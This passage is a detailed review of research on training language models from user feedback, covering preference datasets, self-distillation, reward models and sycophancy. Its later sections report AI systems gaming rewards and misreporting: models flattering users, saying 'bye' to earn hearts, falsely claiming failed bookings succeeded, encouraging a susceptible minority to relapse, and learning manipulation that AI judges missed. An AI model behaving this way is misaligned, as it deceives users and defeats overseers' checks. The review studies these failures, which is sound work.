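1. GPT-4 checks each user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. An earlier project had derived these signs from conversations that users rated with a thumb.
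2. The conversation up to the response that drew the complaint becomes the prompt, and the response itself becomes the rejected one.
3. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example "prefers a firm tone".
4. GPT-4 writes a new response with this summary in its instructions, along with an instruction to be safe. This becomes the preferred response.

In a second version, the model being trained writes both responses. It is given the summary when it writes the preferred response but not when it writes the rejected one. A filter then discards pairs in which the preferred response doesn't follow the user's wishes. The whole dataset has 20,281 examples.

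The team trained three models of up to 8 billion parameters with SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO on the pairs. The length-corrected win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent. It also rose to 32.5 per cent when GPT-4 wrote two responses to ordinary UltraFeedback prompts and picked the better one, so most of the gain didn't require any user feedback. Across the three models and both versions of the data, *WildFeedback* beat UltraFeedback by an average of 1.8 points, though it did worse in one of the six comparisons.

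Wang, Li and colleagues wanted to do without GPT-4's rewrites. Their method, DRIFT, keeps the response that drew a complaint as the rejected one and takes the preferred one from the model in training. They first trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 491 cases in which a user complained and was then satisfied with the revision. After that, each round worked as follows:

1. The current model reads a conversation, including the complaint, with an instruction to improve on the earlier response.
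2. It writes a fresh response, which becomes the preferred one without any check that it is better.
3. The model trains on about 11,000 such pairs with DPO, and the next round starts from the updated model.

On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat users, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 after two rounds. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 9 points, but only by 3 after correcting for length, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. In a longer run of five rounds, the WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round.

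Training on responses that users praised worked much worse. SPIN, an older method, treats a fixed set of good responses as preferred and the model's own responses as rejected. When Wang, Li and colleagues used SPIN with responses that had satisfied ChatGPT's users, the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score fell to 37.9 in two rounds. A response that pleased someone in 2023 may be worse than what a newer model writes.

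This also raises a doubt about DRIFT. The rejected responses came from older ChatGPT models and the preferred ones from a newer Qwen model, so training may, as in delta learning, reward whatever distinguishes the two models' writing, whether or not anyone complained about it. Two of the team's results support this. DRIFT worked nearly as well when the model didn't see the complaint before writing its new response. It also worked on UltraFeedback, which contains no user complaints. The best WildBench scores rose by 2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger on UltraFeedback, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 on real complaints. A direct test would replace the rejected responses with random ChatGPT responses from the same logs.

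### Scoring a response in hindsight

A complaint often concerns only part of a response. When the tenant objects to the apologies, DRIFT still treats the whole letter as rejected, including the correct address and a good closing line. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of self-distillation that can penalize individual tokens. The method needs no stronger model, reward model or feedback classifier.

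For each response $y$ to a conversation $x$, the log also contains the user's next message $o$. The method goes through four steps:

1. The model computes the probability $p_i$ of each token $i$ of $y$, given $x$ and the tokens before it, as usual.
2. The same model computes a second probability $q_i$ for each token, with $o$ added to the prompt and labelled as a future message from the user.
3. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities becomes the token's advantage:

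$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely when the model sees only $x$.

After "Less apologetic, please", the probability of "sorry" in the first line of the letter might fall from 0.40 to 0.05, for an advantage of −2.08. If the address has a probability of 0.90 with or without the complaint, its advantage is zero. In effect, the model learns to write the first draft as if the complaint were already in the prompt.

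A change of topic needs no special handling because the model learns almost nothing from it. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4. The second message is unrelated to the email, so the probabilities hardly change. The evidence is a set of illustrative examples, though training on unfiltered conversations also did little harm.

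The team trained on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 *WildFeedback* conversations, and then on an equally large random sample of WildChat. ChatGPT models had written the responses in both datasets, so the method only approximated learning from the model's own mistakes. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

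| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of these changes are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points means about six more correct responses. Two versions of Olmo 3 also gained less than 2 points on every test. But the gains can't come from imitating ChatGPT, since plain SFT on its logged responses cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score in half, to 18.9.

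The same method can adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's responses beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the responses, so the method might work less well with real people.

The effect of training depends on how the model reacts to the reply. If the tenant's false correction lowers the probability that the model assigns to the correct deadline, training makes the model less likely to give that deadline to the next tenant. If the correction barely changes that probability, training has little effect. Models that readily abandon correct answers under pressure, as Olmo 3 did after training on delta-learning pairs, are thus poorly suited to this method. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from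 manipulation.

The method also can't score a response until a user has replied to it. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models that can score a response before any reply, because they learn from past conversations how satisfied users are likely to be. The training data, called WildFB, come from WildChat, with each user's reaction graded on four ordered levels: rejection, correction, positive engagement, and thanks or praise. The reward models learn from single responses and the order of the levels, so they don't need preference pairs.

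These models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion. They did especially well at preferring correct answers to incorrect ones. *WildReward* attributes this to users' frequent complaints about answers that are long but wrong. That is plausible for errors people notice, such as code that doesn't run.

The satisfaction grades are noisy. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model regrade 30,000 of the WildFB reactions. The model labelled about half of them unclear and matched WildFB on 81 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts.

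### Whether it helps to know what was wrong

A user's follow-up message can explain what was wrong with a response. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether these explanations are useful for training. They took 20,000 conversations with complaints from each of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and had GPT-4o-mini write better responses, once from the original request alone and once with the first response and the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new responses to the original requests.

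GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 questions, averaging 92 tokens, that people wrote for the benchmark. WildBench's requests come from real users and average 499 tokens.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
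| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench, once by almost 20 points. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't help on WildBench either, where random requests from the same logs produced slightly higher scores in every case.

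Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow such instructions less closely. This is likely because the model is trained to produce the improved response from the first request alone. If a tenant asks for "a letter to my landlord" and then complains that it doesn't mention the broken boiler, the improved letter will mention the boiler. The first request doesn't, so the model learns to add things that nobody asked for.

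According to *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a workshop abstract on the same study, the usefulness of feedback depended largely on the quality of the user's first prompt. A complaint shows that the model failed if the request was clear, but may only show what the user forgot to mention if the request was vague.

DRIFT raised WildBench scores, but hiding the complaint from the model made little difference, so the result is stronger evidence about the choice of pairs than about the content of feedback. Self-distillation adjusts the existing response, so it avoids one weakness of Liu, Zhang and Choi's method, which trains on a rewritten response full of new details. It can still teach the model to expect other users to want what only one did. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, self-distillation helped one Qwen model and hurt the other.

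Language models rather than users scored AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench. For *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 detected the complaints, summarised the users' wishes, wrote many of the preferred responses and helped to judge the outcome. Shi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often favoured responses written without regard to the user's wishes, unless they gave it those wishes as a checklist. Even with the checklist, it agreed with human experts on 57 per cent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 63 per cent. Although IFEval and MMLU-Pro don't depend on a judge's preferences, they don't measure users' satisfaction. To find out whether the people who complained would be happier with the new models, a developer would have to let such people use them.

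### Separating corrections from extra wishes

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address the problem of the boiler directly. Their method, SLIFT, splits a reply into separate points and asks how each relates to the original request. Let $V(x)$ be the set of responses that fully satisfy request $x$, and let $V(x; c)$ be those that also satisfy point $c$ of the user's reply. A point is

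- a Fix if $V(x; c) = V(x)$, because every satisfactory response must meet it;
- a Spec if $V(x; c)$ is a smaller, non-empty part of $V(x)$, because it chooses among responses that were all satisfactory;
- Null if it is unclear, conflicts with the request or concerns something else.

If the tenant had stated her deposit in the request, "the deposit was 900, not 800" would be a Fix. "Mention the boiler" is a Spec, and "now write a poem for my sister" is Null. The model assigns these labels itself, so it can label a false correction a Fix if it fails to detect the error.

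Li and colleagues then train on Fixes and Specs separately and ignore Null points. They add two adapters, small sets of trainable parameters, to a frozen model. The Generalist learns from Fixes by self-distillation and changes how the model answers by default. The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads each request with the Generalist's response and either keeps the response or suggests what to add. If it suggests an addition, the Generalist revises the response once.

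Qwen3-8B classified only 19.4 per cent of the points in WildFB as Fixes, 42.9 per cent as Specs and 37.7 per cent as Null. If these labels are roughly right, about four fifths of what users say next gives no reason to change the model's default behaviour. This would help explain why using complaints without filtering them did so badly on WildBench.

After training on 15,000 examples from WildFB, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2. On requests from WildFB, it gained only 1.1 points, with the 8-billion-parameter WildReward model as the judge. The Specialist has to learn when to leave a response unchanged. When Li and colleagues trained it only on cases that needed a change, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, below the model's score before training.

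The best evidence that sorting helps with long tasks comes from MemoryBench, in which a language model plays the user. On long requests that need long answers, self-distillation on whole replies lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 46.7 to 42.1 and Ministral's from 54.7 to 49.8. SLIFT raised them to 49.7 and 57.1. But the simulated feedback was unusually helpful. Another model, which checked whether feedback was relevant, specific and possible to act on, rated it fully usable in 97.0 per cent of the simulated tasks but only 50.4 per cent of those from real users. SLIFT may therefore answer Liu, Zhang and Choi's objection, but its results on long tasks don't come from real users, as theirs did.

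### When a model learns every night

A developer can check a model before releasing it, but nobody is there to catch the mistakes of a model that keeps learning from its user. Kongsilp studied how small errors in interpreting the user's reactions add up. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as a shopping assistant on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts were good enough for the model to train on overnight. Each morning the model took the same test, which WebShop's scoring rule graded from 0 to 100, so the score didn't depend on a language model's judgment.

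Before training, the model scored about 13. The table shows the results of training with different judges, with five runs for most of them. The two readers were separate, frozen models that were given the user's request and reaction but not the purchase.

| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's true score | 63 on average | 61 after a year, in one run |
| The model itself | 27 on average | |
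| The model itself, after reading the user's reply | 23 on average | 5 after a year, in a separate set of runs |
| A reader that graded every reaction | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0–3 in three | |
| A reader that first asked whether the verdict was clear | 53–60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9–22 on day 60 in those four |

When the model judged itself, its score rose to 55 after a week, almost as fast as when it used the true score, and then fell. The decline occurred with all four adapter designs, which suggests that the choice of lessons caused it.

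The reader that graded every reaction failed because of polite users. In one case the assistant bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top grade, so the model trained on the failed attempt. In each of the three runs that collapsed, one to three such examples on the first night were enough to make the model more or less stop buying anything.

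Kongsilp's improved reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and ignores thanks for the effort, sarcasm and vague replies. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for its predecessor, but it also missed more genuine approval. Four of the five runs stayed close to the true-score runs for two weeks and then declined. Almost all their lessons were correct, but there were too few to maintain the skill. The fifth run collapsed after a single mistaken lesson.

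Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). For a model this small, learning from a few attempts that had clearly succeeded worked better than learning from many doubtful ones, at least for a while. The task was also narrow. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase, and the products the model bought matched the requests no better than before. Kongsilp designed the simulated user. Larger models may also judge themselves more reliably.

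In the last experiment, the assistant handled airline and retail customers on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed a booking. The improved reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the examples it selected as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

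## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

A model trained on the approval of Kongsilp's airline customers would learn to earn thanks, whether or not it changed the booking. The case for training on approval rests on three premises:

1. Users can tell better responses from worse ones.
2. They approve of the better ones.
3. Both remain true after training has changed the model to win more approval.

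If users miss errors or prefer agreement to correction, their approval rewards sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Even if approval is a good guide to quality before training, training may raise approval without raising quality.

### Can users tell which response is better?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people can recognise a well-written falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, they imagined a user stating it and asking for a comment, then paired a response that explained why the user was wrong with one that agreed. They made the agreeing response persuasive by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. The crowdworkers tended to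 prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Anthropic's Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the team expected them to judge more reliably than actual users would. The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored a false answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction with an explanation 45 per cent of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time.

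Users do notice cruder flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written in the second half of 2025. Some users recognised empty praise by its wording. Others tested ChatGPT by comparing its verdict with another chatbot's or by submitting ideas they knew were bad. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed flawed business plans, and it supported them all.

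Such tests work only for people who already know the answer or look it up. The tenant can tell that "What a brilliant question!" is flattery, but probably can't tell that a confident paragraph misstates the law on deposits. The posts also can't show how many users never noticed a problem, because those users had nothing to post about.

### Do they approve of the better one?

People who can tell which response is more accurate may still prefer another one. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that crowdworkers preferred a response. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest.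 Truthfulness also raised the chance, so when the more truthful response contradicted the user's beliefs, crowdworkers could prefer either response.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, provides evidence from people using an assistant for their own purposes. It looked for "disempowerment potential" in over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. For example, an assistant might agree with the tenant that her landlord is persecuting her, or write every message of a quarrel for her. Severe cases are rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

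Interactions with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated interactions overall. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't only because people rate personal chats more kindly than technical ones. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted. The classifier often identified those cases from users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

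The study lists several reasons for caution. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response, and the users who gave ratings were self-selected. Users may also genuinely want to defer to the assistant. Noshin and colleagues found that people who were isolated or coping with trauma often sought affirmation from ChatGPT for emotional support, and they argue against removing such responses entirely.

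An experiment that assigns people to assistants at random avoids two of these problems, because nobody chooses whether to rate and each assistant has a comparable group of users. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants from the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be supportive and criticise only gently, and one to agree even if that meant being inaccurate. The fourth, the baseline, had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one assistant and then rated it on five-point scales.

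| Assistant | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Respect, relative to the objective assistant | Satisfaction, relative to the objective assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People were less satisfied with the objective assistant than with any other and found it less respectful. They also trusted it less than the baseline. But neither sycophantic assistant received significantly higher ratings than the baseline, perhaps partly because the baseline was already agreeable. It sided with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time in tests where 50 per cent would be neutral.

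A developer who chose among these assistants by satisfaction alone would reject the most accurate one and have little reason to prefer the baseline to one that abandoned nearly all its correct answers. But the accuracy figures come from a separate test with factual questions, so the participants did not knowingly choose falsehoods. The instructions changed both the assistants' tone and their willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't say which change people disliked. A warmer assistant might be able to disagree without losing approval.

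In the second study, 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four assistants. People made longer additions with the objective assistant than with the mildly sycophantic one, but a language-model grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The objective assistant's greater accuracy under pressure therefore had no detectable benefit on this fairly easy task.

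### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Even if approval is a good guide to the quality of a model's current responses, training on approval changes the responses, and it may not be a good guide to the new ones. Economists and computer scientists call this general problem Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

One result is reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure doesn't improve. For example, a model might open every reply with praise, which earns approval but doesn't help the user. When the harm outweighs the benefit, this is called over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which raising the measured reward strictly lowers the true one.

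Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. When they then optimised a policy for a proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

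One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the original policy's. The gold score then closely followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score is highest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With illustrative values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, picking the best of 4 responses raises the gold score by 0.67. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has $\log d$ in place of the last $d$, but the score again rises and then falls.

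Larger proxies and more preference data improved the gold score. A KL penalty made training stop closer to the original policy, but at any given distance from that policy, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

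Random errors alone can't produce such a decline. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected true quality of a response rises in proportion to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is really only about 1 point better, but a higher score still means a better response. Quality can fall only if the errors are more systematic or include rare but enormous overestimates. By the same reasoning, accidental thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks mostly slow learning, while a consistent taste for flattery can steer training in the wrong direction.

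A model that perfectly predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would still reproduce their errors of judgement. Gao and colleagues' experiment left out this problem because its labels were right by definition, so a proxy that predicted them perfectly would have been harmless.

### Replies, long messages and joy

What a model learns also depends on which reaction counts as approval. Pang, Roller and colleagues compared several reactions in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. For each reaction, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one.

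Crowdworkers compared these replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and agreed with the researchers on over 90 per cent of such questions.

| Reaction to predict | Margin | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
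| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, positive in tone | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, expressing joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Training on signals based only on whether people replied, or how much they wrote, tended to make BlenderBot more controversial or unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that it provoked people into answering. Also requiring people's replies to be positive or joyful had the opposite effect. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 bot replies per row. With samples of that size, the drop in controversial replies from 17.0 to 8.5 per cent is fairly solid, the rise to 24.5 per cent is borderline, and the differences in unfriendliness could be chance.

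Selecting for a user reply of at least 20 words won the most comparisons but also produced one of the highest rates of unfriendly messages, so a single overall verdict can hide an unwanted change. Fewer controversial messages aren't always an improvement either. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids them may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger at an injustice. The experiment only selected among responses that BlenderBot could already write, and reinforcement learning would exploit the classifiers' weaknesses more.

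### Meta's experiment with hearts

Two years later, Meta trained a policy on approval and tested it on the public. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They checked which reactions predicted that a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI, controlling for first-day usage. Love reactions had the strongest positive association, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative one.

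This doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people return, because someone who enjoys chatting with Meta AI may both leave hearts and come back, whatever the individual responses are like.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the probability that a response would earn a heart. Given one response that had earned a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. But it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and many of the responses it scored highest were affectionate farewells. Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably be useful only for tone and style.

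They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward for each version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and predicted hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In each training step, the model wrote four responses and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta AI users then got one of the three versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

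| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger rise is very unlikely to be chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 37 per cent. The interval for the smaller rise runs from about 1 to 19 per cent. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but not noticeably longer. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

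Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but those percentages mean little because reward scores have no natural zero. The differences between scores are easier to interpret, because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts them into preference probabilities. A drop of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the version without hearts about 56 per cent of the time, and a drop of 0.07 about 52 per cent. These are a reward model's estimates rather than people's judgements, and they indicate a moderate loss.

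The version with the highest weight also said goodbye when users weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it replied "Bye!" and promised to be there in future, then did the same for each new message. Hearts often come at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart in the training data, and the model learned to imitate the end of a pleasant conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

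The word "bye" itself can't explain much of the rise in hearts. If messages containing "bye" get hearts at twice the usual rate, increasing their share by 2.1 percentage points raises the overall rate by only about 2 per cent. The more cheerful tone probably mattered more. Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because Meta counted hearts per message. Suppose one chat in 200 ends with a heart. If each chat has five responses, 0.1 per cent of responses get a heart. If the assistant ends each chat after four, the same number of hearts gives a rate of 0.125 per cent, which is a quarter higher.

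The heart-predicting model worked as intended in this experiment. Its scores rose and so did the number of hearts per message, but hearts were a weak measure of quality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

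OpenAI's usual tests, run before any user saw the model, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against its measurements and launched the update because users had responded well.

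By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, in combination, "may have played a part" by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so "likely" amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement, puts more of the blame on feedback and says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal. The update is therefore weaker evidence than Meta's experiment is that training on approval caused the problem, but it is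 good evidence that favourable A/B tests can fail to reveal it.

An added signal can have this effect if it is weighted heavily enough. Suppose a flattering letter scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward, but 1.5 points higher on the reward that predicts thumbs-up feedback. If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of 0.5, the honest letter scores 0.25 points higher overall. At a weight of 0.8, the flattering letter scores 0.2 points higher. Only the weight has changed, so a developer who examined each reward separately would see no difference.

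### Targeting susceptible users

A model could also learn to flatter only those users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and then they trained it on those ratings with KTO.

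In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users who wanted to relapse into drug use or commit theft gave better ratings if the assistant encouraged them, and it learned to do so. The assistant picked up these behaviours within a few rounds.

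Not everyone who asks for help with an addiction rewards encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues made most users reward sound advice and a small minority reward encouragement. Even when the minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them to relapse, while still advising the others properly.

In preference training, the majority's preferences don't necessarily determine how a model responds to a minority of users. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on the reward for each response to a given prompt, $r(x, y)$, and the prompt $x$ includes whatever users have said about themselves. If susceptible users write recognisably different prompts, the best response to them doesn't depend on how many there are. Their number only affects how much training data the model has about them.

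Averages across all users can easily hide such a problem. If the model treats 98 per cent of users well, an A/B test will mostly measure their satisfaction, and the remaining 2 per cent will look satisfied too. In these experiments, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The simulation made targeting easier to learn in some ways. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings, and the team had written signs of gullibility or dependence into the descriptions of susceptible users. Real people may give weaker hints, though the booking problem doesn't require users to be especially gullible. Williams and colleagues also concede that one of their settings, in which users who take harmful advice enjoy the result and rate the assistant higher, is unrealistic. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce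 targeting, but not how often it happens in deployed assistants.

### Several rewards, with limits

The most common safeguard is to combine approval with other rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did. In a weighted sum, though, enough predicted hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell in reply to an unclear message would then earn nothing for its hearts, while a farewell to someone who is leaving would still be rewarded. They did not test this, and instead limited the damage by trying several weights and noting where visible reward hacking began.

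A limit protects only what the other rewards measure. A helpfulness model trained on the preferences of annotators who like agreement won't do much against sycophancy. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, using 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, so this model would not have counteracted the preference for them suggested by users' thumbs ratings.

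Safeguards can also make a problem harder to see. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the model did better on safety tests. Using AI judges to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better, though the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the judges missed.

In a simpler approach, Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, at the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The responses chosen with these scores were less sycophantic than those chosen in the usual way. A reward model that could recognise every truthful response would have done much better. For the hardest misconceptions, choosing among 4,096 responses with perfect scoring left about 25 per cent sycophantic, compared with about 75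 per cent with the ordinary reward model.

Stopping training early can help too, but the developer has to know when quality begins to fall. Gao and colleagues could tell because they had the gold score. A developer training on user feedback has no such score and needs another independent measure of quality. OpenAI's experience suggests that the impressions of a few experienced testers may be a better measure than a large number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over testers' concerns even if A/B tests look good, and that it will include tests for sycophancy in its reviews.

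### Waiting for a better signal

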